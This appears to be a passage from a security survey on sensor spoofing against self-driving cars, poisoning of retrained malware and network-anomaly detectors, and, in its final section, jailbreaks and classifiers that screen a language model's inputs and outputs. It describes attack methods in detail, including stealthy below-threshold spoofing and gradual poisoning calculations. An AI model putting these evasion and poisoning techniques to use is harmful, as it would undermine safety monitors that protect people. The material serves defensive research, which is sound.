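NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which cover US government online services, prohibit voice comparison for logging in but permit face recognition if it includes a check for presentation attacks. Users must combine any biometric with something they physically have, such as a registered phone. NIST reasons that biometric features are not secret and that the usual measure of false matches does not account for deliberate impersonation.

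These guidelines do not bind banks. Jakimenko (2026), in *New anti-deepfake rules ignore a key risk AI creates for banks*, argues that the EU's AI Act also fails to set rules on identity verification. It is less clear what banks have changed. PYMNTS's *Banks Rethink Identity Checks as AI Fakes Voices and Faces* (2026) describes an industry that is reconsidering its checks, which does not mean it has abandoned voice authentication.

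Impersonation can also succeed without going through a bank's voice check. McConvey (2026), in *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud*, reports that fraudsters used AI impersonation to steal €95 million from the Italian bank Fideuram. A countermeasure on the customer phone line would not necessarily have processed any of the fraudsters' messages.

A bank that followed NIST's approach would not accept a voice as authorisation for a payment. It could still use the countermeasure's score to decide which calls need extra care, and ask customers to approve large payments in the app on their registered phone. A fraudster with a cloned voice would then also need the phone, or have to talk the customer into approving the payment.

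## Detecting false sensor readings in self-driving vehicles

A self-driving car may have only a second to respond to a doubtful sensor reading, whereas a bank that doubts a caller's voice can ask the customer to confirm a payment in the app. The car can injure people by braking for a nonexistent obstacle or by ignoring a real one.

### False echoes and false satellite signals

Many self-driving cars rely on LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. It fires a pulse in a known direction, times the echo and records a point at distance

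d = ct / 2

where t is the time until the echo returns and c is the speed of light, about 0.3 metres per nanosecond (a billionth of a second). The echo from a car 30 metres away returns after 200 nanoseconds. If an attacker's laser sends a stronger pulse into the sensor after only 40 nanoseconds, the sensor records a point 6 metres away instead.

The points form a point cloud, a three-dimensional picture that a learned model called an object detector uses to find vehicles and people. An attacker who controls enough points can make a fake car appear on an empty road, or hide a real pedestrian by scattering the pedestrian's points.

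Satellite positioning has a similar weakness. A GPS receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites, and an attacker can transmit imitation signals timed to make it calculate a different position. *SAVIOR* (Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues, 2020) cites reports that false signals affected the navigation of more than 24 ships in the Black Sea.

Encryption and signatures do not help detect a false signal, because the sensor has in fact measured that signal, just as a phone can validly sign a video of a photograph.

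### A monitor outside the driving software

Self-driving software usually works in stages. Perception turns sensor data into a list of objects and an estimated position, planning chooses a path, and control turns the path into steering, acceleration and braking. The 2025 survey *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri) warns that an error in perception can spread through the later stages and grow, with little or no human oversight to catch it.

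A monitor is a separate program that checks the data before the vehicle acts on it. It can sit just after perception and test each detected object, or just before the motors and compare the vehicle's measured motion with its expected motion. These checks use physical invariants, which Akowuah and Kong define as properties that a physical system always has. For example, a laser beam cannot pass through a car door, and a car cannot jump sideways.

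Monitors mainly check whether one sensor's data is physically plausible, whether the readings fit a model of the vehicle's motion, and whether different sensors agree.

Engineers can test a separate monitor on recorded drives and replace it without retraining the perception model. The monitor can also be small enough to examine closely. SAVIOR, which Quinonez and colleagues built for drones and small cars, added 920 lines of code to a drone's software and used about 5% of the drone's processor time. The version for a model car had 231 lines and used about 2%.

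Although SAVIOR is a separate monitor, it gets its readings from other parts of the software, so malicious code there could deceive or bypass it. Quinonez and colleagues write that resisting such code would require the monitor to read the sensors directly and be the only module allowed to command the motors.

### Cars that laser beams pass through

CARLO, a defence from *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020), checks whether a detected car is physically plausible. A real car 5 to 8 metres ahead produces about 2,000 lidar points, but object detectors accepted fakes with only 60. Cars partly hidden behind other cars in the training recordings also have few points, and the three detectors examined in the paper did not check whether anything was blocking the view.

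An object detector marks each supposed car with a box. CARLO first calculates what share of the points in that direction lie behind the box:

g = points behind the box / all points in the direction of the box

A real car blocks most of the sensor's beams, so g, the fraction of the recorded points that lie behind the car, is small. If a supposed car has 60 points and the sensor records another 900 behind it, g is 900/960, or about 0.94, which suggests that the car is fake.

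When echoes from the ground make a case unclear, CARLO divides the box into cells 25 centimetres wide and calculates how many cells the laser beams crossed without hitting anything. This test separates real cars from fakes more clearly but takes about 100 milliseconds per car, compared with 5 for the first test. Because CARLO uses it only in unclear cases, the average is 8.5 milliseconds.

The researchers tested CARLO by adding false points to scans from KITTI, a public collection of driving data. CARLO cut the success rate of the largest attacks, which used up to 200 false points, from over 95% to below 9.5%. The average success rate across attack sizes was about 5.5% with CARLO. It caught about 95% of the fakes, and at least 99.5% of its alarms were correct, though that share would be lower on real roads, where fakes are rare. All the false alarms concerned real cars at least 40 metres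 away. The researchers also tried to evade CARLO by making the detector draw a smaller box, but failed.

Sun and colleagues also designed a new object detector that makes better use of information about which objects block others from view, which reduced the attacks' success rate to about 2.3%. Using it requires training a new model, whereas CARLO works with existing ones.

The main weakness of these tests is the limit of 200 false points, which was the most that the team's equipment could reliably produce.

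### Newer LiDAR units

Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) greatly exceeded that limit in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*. With better lenses and electronics, they injected more than 6,000 points across more than 80 degrees, enough to draw a complete car. The fake car also replaces the echoes from behind it, so it would probably pass CARLO's tests.

However, the attack could draw a chosen shape on only one of the seven units in this part of the study, the VLP-16, an old model that most earlier researchers had used. To place a false point precisely, an attacker has to predict when the sensor will fire, but many newer units vary the timing at random to avoid interference from other LiDARs. If a unit fires 100 nanoseconds earlier or later than the attacker expects, the false point moves by 15 metres.

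In simulations with five object detectors, between 80% and 100% of attacks succeeded when the sensor's timing was fixed. With the random timing of newer units, the average for each detector fell to between 16% and 34%. The training data also made a large difference. Despite random timing, one detector accepted every fake car when trained on the nuScenes dataset, but only 16% when trained on Waymo's. The nuScenes version could recognise a car from as few as ten points, which made it easier to fool with a fake car but harder to stop from detecting a real one.

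An attacker can hide an object from a sensor without precise timing. Sato and colleagues fired a million pulses a second at the sensor, which then recorded points at random distances of up to 150 metres instead of the real object.

Some newer units resist this with pulse fingerprinting. The Hesai XT32, for example, appears to send pulses in pairs and accept only echoes with the right gap between them. The researchers simulated a car driving towards a parked one at 40 km/h and began the attack at various distances. The table shows how many of ten runs ended in a collision.

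| LiDAR unit | Attack begins at 10 m | 15 m | 17 m | 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 (fixed timing) | 0 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Helios (random timing) | 0 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| XT32 (fingerprinting) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

More complex fingerprints would be harder to imitate but need more pulses. Eye safety limits the total laser power, so a unit that sends N pulses per measurement can give each only 1/N of the power, which reduces its range by a factor of about √N. Using four pulses instead of one would cut the range from 200 metres to about 100.

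### Tests on moving vehicles

A stronger attack soon overcame the XT32's fingerprinting. In the 2025 paper *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues fired up to 24 million laser pulses a second, so that some matched the right gap by chance. The laser would have overheated if it had fired continuously at this rate, so it fired only while the LiDAR was scanning the target. Within an angle wide enough to hide a pedestrian, the attack removed 96% of the XT32's points and all of the points from the AT128, another LiDAR with fingerprinting.

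The team also tested attacks on a car driving along a private road at up to 60 km/h towards a pedestrian standing two metres from the lane. An infrared camera located the LiDAR from 110 metres away by the light it emits, and a motor kept the attacking lasers pointed at it. When the LiDAR had random timing but no fingerprinting, the simpler attack hid the pedestrian at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, which is the braking distance at 60 km/h, excluding reaction time.

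The results for the AT128 are less conclusive. At 60 km/h, the attack always hid the pedestrian when the car was more than 40 metres away, but succeeded only 50% of the time at 20 to 30 metres. The object detector missed the pedestrian about half the time at that distance even without an attack, so there is little sign that the attack had any effect there.

In a further test, the open-source driving software Autoware controlled a small development vehicle with an older LiDAR. At 5 km/h the vehicle hit an inflatable car that the attack had hidden, and at 15 km/h it stopped for a non-existent wall. The team did not test commercial robotaxis, which may have their own protections, but warned several companies before publishing.

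According to Sato and colleagues, this kind of jamming should be easy to notice because it scatters points in a distinctive way. Recovering the real scene is harder. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) explains that the false points cannot be distinguished from genuine ones using the point cloud alone, and proposes working from the full waveform, the raw signal that a LiDAR normally reduces to points.

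Another approach is to improve the fingerprint. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) presents a prototype chip with a range of up to 120 metres that varies both the strength and the timing of its pulses. The method protected 73% of the point cloud during an attack, which is a useful improvement, but the unprotected 27% could include a pedestrian.

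### Comparing the sensors with a model of motion

SAVIOR checks whether a vehicle's sensor readings match how it should be moving. It predicts the next reading from the vehicle's recent state and the commands sent to its motors, using equations with constants that engineers have fitted to recorded trips. For example, a car travelling straight at 10 metres per second should move 1 metre in a tenth of a second. If GPS reports that it moved 1.9 metres, the gap r between prediction and measurement is 0.9 metres.

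A single gap may just be noise, so SAVIOR keeps a running total with the cumulative-sum rule:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + |r(t)| − b)

Here S starts at 0, and b is an allowance for ordinary error. The monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold.

Suppose b is 0.5 and the threshold is 3. A steady gap of 0.9 adds 0.4 to S at each step, so S first passes the threshold at the eighth step, when it reaches 3.2 and triggers the alarm. A single gap of 2.5 raises S to only 2, and S falls back to zero over the next four steps if the readings match the predictions again. At ten readings a second, eight steps take 0.8 seconds, during which a car at 60 km/h travels 13 metres.

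Quinonez and colleagues tested SAVIOR on a drone, a model car and a flight simulator. They replaced the sensor readings in software instead of transmitting false signals. In two examples, SAVIOR detected a false GPS position after 0.2 seconds and a half-metre error in the model car's camera-based steering after 0.1 seconds. On the drone, it detected nearly all attacks with a false alarm rate below 2%. An earlier detector, which used simpler equations and restarted its count every three seconds, had a false alarm rate of about 40% when it detected nearly all attacks.

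The equations did not include wind, so simulated gusts that pushed the drone off course set off false alarms. The researchers found that adding a wind sensor could help prevent these alarms.

### Attacks that stay below the threshold

With the same settings, a steady gap of 0.45 never raises an alarm because it is smaller than b, so S stays at zero. If each prediction starts from the last false reading, ten such steps shift the estimated position by 4.5 metres. An attacker who knows the settings and can calculate the predictions can do slightly better. A first gap of 3.5 brings S to exactly 3, and a gap of 0.5 at every later step keeps it there.

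Lowering b to 0.4 would expose the gap of 0.45, but only at the 61st step. It could also cause false alarms. If rough roads and ordinary GPS errors produced a steady gap of 0.42, S would rise by 0.02 at each step and set off an alarm after about 15 seconds, even with no attack. Raising the threshold would delay that false alarm, but it would also delay alarms for real attacks and let the attacker begin with a larger jump.

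More accurate predictions let engineers lower b without causing as many false alarms. Quinonez and colleagues tested a 20-second stealthy attack on a drone's altitude reading. The drone crashed with the earlier detector, but with SAVIOR it drifted slowly from its intended height and returned after the attack ended.

Attackers can also exploit software that works out a vehicle's position by matching successive LiDAR scans. Such software ignores points that seem to have moved too far between scans. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026), in *D-SLAMSpoof*, designed an attack that moves a false wall as fast as possible without exceeding that limit. In their simulations, the wall moved between 1 and 50 metres from the vehicle over five seconds, or just under a metre per scan at ten scans a second. The attack also disrupted positioning in real-world tests, in places with many buildings and other features,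 where earlier attacks had failed.

ISD-SLAM defends against laser attacks on LiDAR by comparing the speed and direction that the LiDAR software calculates with those from motion sensors and wheel rotation, which a laser cannot alter. It detected the position errors caused by these attacks with over 90% accuracy.

### Checking position against the lane lines

Road cars need especially precise checks, because an error of less than half a metre can take them out of their lane. Fast driving and bends also make their motion harder to predict. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, adapted SAVIOR's approach to road cars and found that it did little better than random guessing.

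Advanced systems usually combine GPS with LiDAR and motion sensors, which should limit the effect of one false source. But *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won et al., 2020) showed that false GPS signals could still mislead the combined estimate. The attacker first shifts the GPS position sideways by a small amount, such as 0.5 metres, and waits for the car to drift. That drift suggests that the combined estimate has become vulnerable, so the attacker then multiplies the shift by, say, 1.2 every second. After ten seconds, the shift reaches 3.1 metres, close to the width of a lane. The paper's method for choosing the starting shift and multiplier took at most half a day, and the values it found worked more than 80% of the time on average.

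LD³, a defence proposed in 2023, uses a camera to measure where the car is between the lane lines and compares this with the position estimated by combining data from several sensors. The comparison is useful because that estimate does not normally use lane lines. On recorded drives, LD³ detected every attack before the car touched the edge of its lane, with no false alarms. The recordings covered varied conditions, but a fleet that drives millions of kilometres would probably still have some false alarms. Attacks designed to stay below the detection threshold could not push the car far enough to succeed.

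LD³ cannot make this comparison where there are no lane lines, such as at junctions. Attackers may rarely be able to exploit this gap, because they cannot choose when the combined estimate becomes vulnerable. Of 1,813 attack attempts that Shen and colleagues analysed, only 15 reached their goal on a stretch without lane lines. More seriously, the researchers did not consider an attacker who deceives both the camera and the position estimate at once, which they judged difficult.

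### What the vehicle does after an alarm

SAVIOR raises an alarm but leaves the choice of response to future work. The safest response depends on the attack. If a monitor deletes a detected car that it classifies as fake, a false alarm could cause a collision, so it is safer to slow down while other sensors check. But if the vehicle stops at every alarm, an attacker can block traffic just by triggering the monitor.

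LD³ stops the car in its lane. While the car brakes, LD³ combines the camera's measurement with the position estimate and gives less weight to whichever would move the car sideways more aggressively. In a test, a vehicle-sized chassis using LD³ stopped in the middle of its lane. Without LD³, it left the lane and the researchers had to stop it themselves. Stopping in a lane is risky on a busy road, but it gives the attacker less time to influence the car.

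A vehicle can also keep operating on its remaining sensors. After an alarm, ISD-SLAM stops using the LiDAR position and relies on the motion sensors. When the attack ends, it restarts the LiDAR software and joins the new track to the old one. In *Software-based Realtime Recovery from Sensor Attacks on Robotic Vehicles*, Choi, Kate and colleagues (2020) report that their software prevented crashes during attacks on multiple sensors.

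This works only for a short time, because small errors accumulate. At 60 km/h, an error of one degree in the car's heading moves its estimated position sideways by 0.29 metres every second. Nagata and colleagues cite an analysis in which an error of 0.29 metres could take a car out of its lane on an ordinary road, or 0.74 metres on a highway. Some earlier recovery methods therefore relied on a person to take over quickly, which is impossible in a car without a driver.

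In 2025, Sato and colleagues still described how a car should respond to jamming as an open problem, but suggested that slowing down would often help. In their 60 km/h test, the attack was already hiding the pedestrian at 60 to 70 metres. A car that braked as soon as it detected the jamming would have had about three times the distance it needed to stop.

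## Retraining malware and intrusion detectors as attacks change

Malware, software built to harm or steal from its users, keeps changing because its writers alter it to avoid detection. A detector trained on last year's examples therefore gets worse with time, whereas the equations in a vehicle motion monitor stay valid because the physics doesn't change. Researchers can measure the detector's decline month by month because public collections record roughly when each program appeared.

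### Training on the future

*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) retested two well-known detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. DREBIN uses features such as the permissions an app requests, while MaMaDroid uses patterns in how an app calls Android's built-in functions.

The usual test splits the apps at random into ten groups, trains the detector on nine and tests it on the tenth, then repeats this until every group has been used for testing. A detector tested on an app from 2014 may therefore have been trained on apps from 2016. This makes the test much too easy, because malware comes in families of close relatives, and a detector trained on one member can often recognise the rest. In real use, the detector has to classify apps from new families before anyone has labelled an example.

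Pendlebury and colleagues compared results using the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of alarms that are real) and recall R (the share of attacks caught):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

With random training and test splits, DREBIN scored 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. When the researchers trained the detectors on data from 2014 and tested them on data from 2015 and 2016, DREBIN's score fell to 0.58 and MaMaDroid's to 0.32. Over those two years, DREBIN caught an average of 48% of the malware each month, and 75% of its alarms were correct.

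An unrealistically high share of malware inflates scores further. MaMaDroid reached 0.97 with random splits when 90% of the apps were malicious, but estimates of the actual share among Android apps range from 6% to 19%. A third error is to collect malware from one period and harmless apps from another, since the detector may then learn to tell old apps from new ones.

These errors can also lead a buyer to choose the wrong product. MaMaDroid had the highest score in the original papers but the lowest in the realistic test. A third detector, which used deep learning, scored highest in that test with 0.64, although DREBIN did better for the first few months.

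### One round of retraining

Suppose an app store receives 60,000 new apps a month. Its engineers might update their detector as follows:

1. They collect the month's apps and record the date and source of each.
2. The current detector gives each app a score from 0 (harmless) to 1 (malicious), and the engineers select those it is least sure about.
3. Analysts examine the selected apps and label them.
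4. The engineers add these apps to the training data and retrain the detector.
5. They test the new version on labelled apps that it has not trained on.
6. If it passes, they release it to a few users, then to everyone, and keep the old version in case they need to go back to it.

The second step matters because labelling is slow. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 programs a day by hand, or about 1,700 a month, which is less than 3% of the store's new apps.

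Choosing which examples to label is called active learning. In the simplest method, uncertainty sampling, an analyst labels the apps with the least certain scores, such as 0.48 rather than 0.02 or 0.97. The table shows how much this helped when Pendlebury and colleagues retrained the two detectors every month.

| Share of new apps labelled | Labels over two years | DREBIN's F1 | MaMaDroid's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
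| None | 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 1% | 709 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 5% | 3,589 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| 10% | 7,189 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| All | 71,988 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

Labelling 5% of the apps gave DREBIN about 85% of the improvement that came from labelling all of them. But even with every app labelled, neither detector regained its score from the random test. *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the paper, also warns that retrained detectors may not perform consistently over time.

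Uncertainty sampling misses malware that the detector confidently scores as benign. If a new malware family gets a score of 0.02, no analyst will look at it, so the store should spend part of its labelling budget on apps chosen at random.

The store can also quarantine uncertain apps until an analyst has examined them. *DRMD* (2025) notes that the same measures of uncertainty can be used for both quarantine and active learning. In the TESSERACT experiments, quarantine raised DREBIN's F1 score to 0.72 without retraining, but it held back 10,283 apps, or one in seven. MaMaDroid's F1 score fell from 0.32 to 0.28 with 3,595 apps quarantined, presumably because many of its wrong predictions had high confidence scores.

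### Fifty to 400 labels a month

Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023), in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, tried to improve a detector more with each label. They first confirmed that detectors degrade over time, finding that the F1 score of one trained on a year of apps fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months.

Their detector has two parts. An encoder turns each app into a list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point on a map, and a classifier uses the point's position to decide whether the app is malicious. Training places members of the same malware family very close together and different families fairly close, but keeps malicious and harmless apps at least twice as far apart as different families. This is meant to make new families land near other malware. An earlier encoder that treated all families as unrelated put half the apps from one new family in or near the harmless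 region.

To choose apps for labelling, the method provisionally accepts the detector's verdict on each app and checks how well it fits similar apps that are already labelled. If those include both harmless and malicious apps, the fit is poor and the method sends the new app to an analyst. It doesn't send a slightly changed member of a known family, because the verdict fits well.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on two collections of apps, each about 10% malware. They trained the detector on the first year, used the next six months to choose settings, then updated it every month and tested it on the following month's apps. The table shows the average share of malware missed by their detector and by a simpler one, a linear model with uncertainty sampling.

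| Labels per month | 2013–2018, new method | 2013–2018, simpler detector | 2020–2021, new method | 2020–2021, simpler detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15% | 17% | 28% | 49% |
| 100 | 14% | 15% | 27% | 43% |
| 200 | 9% | 14% | 28% | 40% |
| 400 | 8% | 13% | 21% | 35% |

Without updates, a detector would have missed, on average, 38% of the malware in the older collection. Both methods in the table kept false alarm rates below 1%. With 200 labels a month, the new method's rate on the older apps was 0.48%. That is low enough when a tenth of apps are malicious, but if only one in 1,000 were, about 84% of alarms would be false.

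The newer apps were much harder to classify, and raising the budget from 50 to 200 labels did not help the new method. Most of the method's advantage on these apps probably came from its encoder. When Chen and colleagues combined the same encoder with a different way of choosing apps and a simpler classifier, the detector still missed only 29% of the malware with 200 labels.

Results would probably be worse with real analysts. The study's labels came from antivirus verdicts collected long after the apps appeared, not from analysts. In the newer collection, an app counted as malicious only if more than 15 antivirus products flagged it, and as harmless only if none did. This excluded the ambiguous apps, which analysts find hardest.

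### Replacing analysts with the model's own labels

Later research has concentrated on reducing the need for analysts. One approach is pseudo-labelling, in which the detector labels new apps itself and trains on the labels it is most confident about. Some of those labels may be wrong, and training on them can reinforce the detector's errors. Chen and colleagues report that DroidEvolver, an early system of this kind, quickly poisoned itself without an attacker's involvement.

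*ADAPT* (2025) selects these labels more carefully and reports that this can delay the decline. It acknowledges that human labels may eventually become necessary, and also tests combining self-labelling with analysts' labels for the 50 most uncertain apps each month. *CITADEL* (2025) also combines self-labelling with a small labelling budget, and compares its method with that of Chen and colleagues on four collections of Android apps. It argues that earlier work relied too heavily on a steady supply of labels and on short tests. Work on the problem continued in 2026 with *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026).

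A confident wrong label does little harm if an analyst corrects it the next month. If nobody checks, an attacker only has to make malware that the detector confidently labels harmless, and the detector will then add it to its own training data with that label.

### When the attacker supplies the new data

Detectors are retrained on new data, some of which comes from the attackers they are meant to stop. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* notes that security companies often gather malware from public repositories and from honeypots, decoy computers set up to be attacked. An attacker can contribute to either without breaking into anything, much as someone who buys an expired domain can change a web dataset.

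Correct labels do not always prevent this. *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) describes an attack on the spam filter SpamBayes that used spam emails full of ordinary words. The filter's owner would correctly label these emails as spam, and the filter would then learn to associate ordinary words with spam. Adding 101 of these emails to a training set of 10,000 made the filter block so much legitimate mail that it became unusable.

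*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studies how an attacker who wants to go unnoticed can make a detector for large computer networks miss an attack. The detector looks for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim with traffic, and retrains every week because normal traffic changes.

It uses principal component analysis, which finds the few directions in which data vary most. Traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together, so four directions account for most of the normal variation. Every five minutes, the detector measures how much of the current traffic these directions do not account for and raises an alarm if that amount is too large.

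Before flooding a route, the attacker sends junk traffic along it, and sends more when the route is already busy. This makes traffic on the route vary more. When the detector retrains, it treats the extra variation as normal, so less of the flood looks abnormal.

Rubinstein and colleagues tested the attack on traffic recorded in 2004 from Abilene, a US research network with 144 routes between its sites. They poisoned one week of data, trained the detector on it, and simulated a flood on each route in every five-minute period of the next week. The detector missed 3.67% of the floods without poisoning, and 28% when the junk traffic raised average traffic on the affected links by 10%. An attacker who could see all traffic, including future traffic, could have raised this to 38%, though nobody has that knowledge in practice.

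#### Poisoning a little more each week

Before it retrains, the detector discards any traffic it has flagged, which should remove a sudden burst of junk. The researchers therefore tried increasing the junk gradually, so that each week's amount looked nearly normal to a detector trained on the previous week's traffic.

When the attacker increased traffic on the affected links by 5% a week, the detector discarded only about 5% of the junk traffic and was missing half of the floods after three weeks. At 15% a week, it discarded more at first but was missing over 70% of the floods after three weeks. To make the detector miss half of the floods by poisoning it within a single week, the attacker had to increase traffic by about 18%.

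The gradual attack used simulated traffic, so it is not strictly comparable with the one-week attack. The researchers simulated the traffic because the real network changed too much for the detector to work reliably from one week to the next. Ordinary change on that scale would also make slow poisoning harder to notice.

#### How much the robust version helped

The team's defence, also called ANTIDOTE, replaces the statistics that a few extreme values can distort. The original method measures variation by the standard deviation, while ANTIDOTE uses the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance from the median. For the readings 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14, the standard deviation is about 1.6 and the median absolute deviation is 1. If an attacker changes the 14 to 60, the standard deviation rises to about 22 but the median absolute deviation stays at 1.

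ANTIDOTE also sets its alarm threshold from medians. According to Nelson, it performed about as well as the original detector on clean data and missed about half as many floods for any given amount of junk in the one-week attack. So when the junk increased traffic by 10%, ANTIDOTE missed roughly 14% of the floods, still nearly four times the original detector's miss rate on clean data.

### Why forgetting helps the attacker

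Whoever retrains a detector must also decide what to do with its old data. In *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) worked out how this choice affects an attacker for a simple detector that represents each event, such as a web server request, as a point. The detector calculates the mean c of n past points and accepts any new point within a distance r of c.

Suppose the attacker wants the detector to accept a malicious request six radii from the centre. The attacker has to drag the centre five radii towards the request, and can do this only by adding points that the detector accepts. The best point to add is always at the edge of the accepted region, at distance r from the current centre in the direction of the request.

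If the detector keeps all its data, the first attack point is one of n + 1 points and moves the mean by r/(n + 1). The second moves it by r/(n + 2), and so on. After i attack points, the total shift is

r/(n + 1) + r/(n + 2) + … + r/(n + i) ≤ r ln(1 + i/n)

Each point has less effect than the one before. To move the centre by five radii, the attacker needs ln(1 + i/n) to be at least 5, so

i ≥ n(e⁵ − 1) ≈ 147n

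With n = 1,000, that is about 147,000 points.

Now suppose the detector always uses n points and drops an old one whenever it adds a new one. If it drops a point at random, each attack point moves the centre by r/n on average, however many came before, so the total shift is about

r i/n

With n = 1,000, the attacker needs about 5,000 points, or one twenty-ninth as many. A script could send that many web requests in minutes.

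Kloft and Laskov also tried dropping the old point closest to the new one, which should preserve more variety in the data. In their simulations, the shift still grew in proportion to the number of attack points, and the advantage over random removal mostly disappeared when each point had many dimensions.

Keeping every data point prevents the detector from following legitimate changes, even though it looks safer. After a million points, a new one can move the centre by at most a millionth of the radius, whether it comes from an attacker or a legitimate user. If the website's owner redesigns its forms, the detector may raise false alarms for a very long time.

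#### Limiting the attacker's share

These calculations assume that every new point comes from the attacker. If honest users also send points, they pull the centre back. Suppose a share v of the new points comes from the attacker and the centre has already moved a distance D. The attacker's points push it outwards by vr/n per step on average, while honest points pull it back by (1 − v)D/n. The two balance when

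D = r v/(1 − v)

and the average shift never goes beyond this, however long the attack lasts. An attacker who supplies 5% of the points can move the centre by about a twentieth of a radius, and one who supplies half can move it by one radius. A shift of five radii requires five-sixths of all the points.

This guarantee is much stronger than the one from keeping all the data, and it still lets the detector discard old data. It assumes that honest behaviour stays the same and that the detector accepts all of it, and it applies only to this simple detector. In the Abilene tests, a 10% increase in traffic was enough to do serious damage, because the attacker was changing the detector's estimate of normal variation rather than its average.

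In a longer report, *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010), Kloft and Laskov add a limit on false alarms. As the centre moves towards the attacker's target, some legitimate points on the other side fall outside the accepted region and raise false alarms. An operator who stops retraining when false alarms rise can therefore limit how far the attacker moves the centre.

### Safeguards and the time they take

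The app store is slow to react even without safeguards. If it updates its detector monthly, an average of 15 days pass between the appearance of a new malware family and the end of that month's collection. Labelling 200 apps at 80 a day takes another two and a half working days. Weekly updates would cut that first delay to an average of three or four days, but the same analysts could then label only about 50 apps per update.

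Human labels protect the store from the errors a detector makes when it labels its own data. Antivirus verdicts are a quicker alternative, but Pendlebury and colleagues cite evidence that they take about a year to stop changing. The store cannot wait that long, because a detector can get much worse in six months. It could train on early verdicts and correct them as they change, which adds no delay but leaves some wrong labels in the training data for a while.

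An attacker can also waste the analysts' time. If the store labels the 200 most uncertain apps each month, an attacker could use up all of that month's labels by uploading 200 strange but harmless apps. Reserving some labels for a random sample would help, since the attacker's apps would be only a tiny part of that sample.

An app store can limit how many training examples it takes from any one developer, and a network operator can do the same for each customer. These limits take almost no time to apply, but they make the detector adapt more slowly when a legitimate change comes mainly from one source, such as a large developer that adopts a new programming tool. Like limits on queries, they are also weaker against an attacker with many accounts.

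**Held-out tests.** Before releasing a new version, engineers can test it on labelled examples kept out of its training data. Averages can hide a targeted attack, as they do in liveness tests. Suppose an attacker poisons one of Abilene's 144 routes, so that the detector misses 28% of floods on that route and still misses 3.67% on the others. The overall miss rate rises only to 3.84%, a change too small to notice. A test that reports each route separately would reveal the problem straight away.

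The engineers should also compare the new version with one from several months ago. If they compare it only with last week's, an attacker who makes small enough changes can pass every test.

Test data have to be recent to include new malware, but recent data may also contain the attacker's examples. The store could keep one test set from sources that outsiders cannot influence and another from the latest apps. It can use newly labelled apps for testing first and then add them to the training data for the next update, so it doesn't waste any. The detector then learns from them one update late, a delay of a month if updates are monthly.

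Nelson's dissertation describes a stricter check called Reject On Negative Impact, which leaves out training examples that make the filter worse. To test examples one at a time, engineers train the detector with and without each one. If one training run took ten minutes, checking 200 apps this way would take about 33 hours on one machine. The check suits attacks like the spam emails, where a single message can do noticeable harm. It would be weaker against a gradual attack in which no single example changes much.

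Delaying the release of a new version by a week gives analysts time to correct labels and lets engineers run it alongside the old one to see where the two disagree, but users wait a week longer for protection against new malware. Chen and colleagues' detector lost 0.23 of its F1 score in six months, or about 0.01 a week if the decline was steady, so a week's delay should lower F1 only slightly on average. The loss could be larger when a new malware family is spreading quickly. In these cases, the store can block the exact files by their hashes within minutes, before the retrained detector is released, but this will not stop altered copies. Companies that filter the inputs of language models have a similar problem, often with less time to respond.

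**Rollback.** If a release turns out to be bad, the store can restore the previous version within minutes. It then loses protection against malware that only the newer version had learned to detect, and it still has to find and remove the bad data before retraining.

Gradual poisoning makes rollback harder, because last week's version may be poisoned too. Engineers need to find the last version from before the attack began, so they must keep many old versions and a record of which data went into each. If the poisoning has gone on for three weeks, rolling back loses at least three weeks of updates.

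In Chen and colleagues' experiments, continuing to train from the previous month's weights usually gave a more accurate detector than retraining from scratch. But a detector that continues from old weights can retain the effects of poisoned examples even after engineers have deleted those examples. Retraining from scratch on cleaned data removes this risk but takes longer.

An attacker may also want to trigger a rollback, because an old detector misses recent malware but still has a valid signature. Phones should therefore accept an older version only with a fresh signed instruction that names it, and the store should require two people to approve that instruction. The second approval might delay an emergency rollback by a few minutes.

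## Classifiers that screen a language model's inputs and outputs

Developers train language models to refuse some requests, such as those for help making a chemical weapon, but users keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer anyway. Some developers therefore add separate classifiers, which they can update without retraining the model. An input classifier checks the request, and an output classifier checks the answer as the model produces it and can cut it off mid-sentence.

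A screening classifier learns from examples of forbidden and allowed content, whereas an anomaly detector learns what is normal. The classifier should block a polite, ordinary-looking request for a nerve agent recipe but allow an unusual but harmless request for a poem about drains. It covers only the subjects its developers chose, so one trained on chemical weapons will not stop a fraudster from using the model to draft messages to a bank's customers.

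### From written rules to a trained classifier

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic builds its filters:

1. Engineers write a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which they call a constitution. For chemical weapons, the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry, and the forbidden list includes purifying restricted chemicals.
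2. A language model without safety training writes requests in each category, then harmful and harmless answers to them.
3. Software produces more examples by translating and rewording these and by applying known jailbreaks. A language model also invents new attacks.
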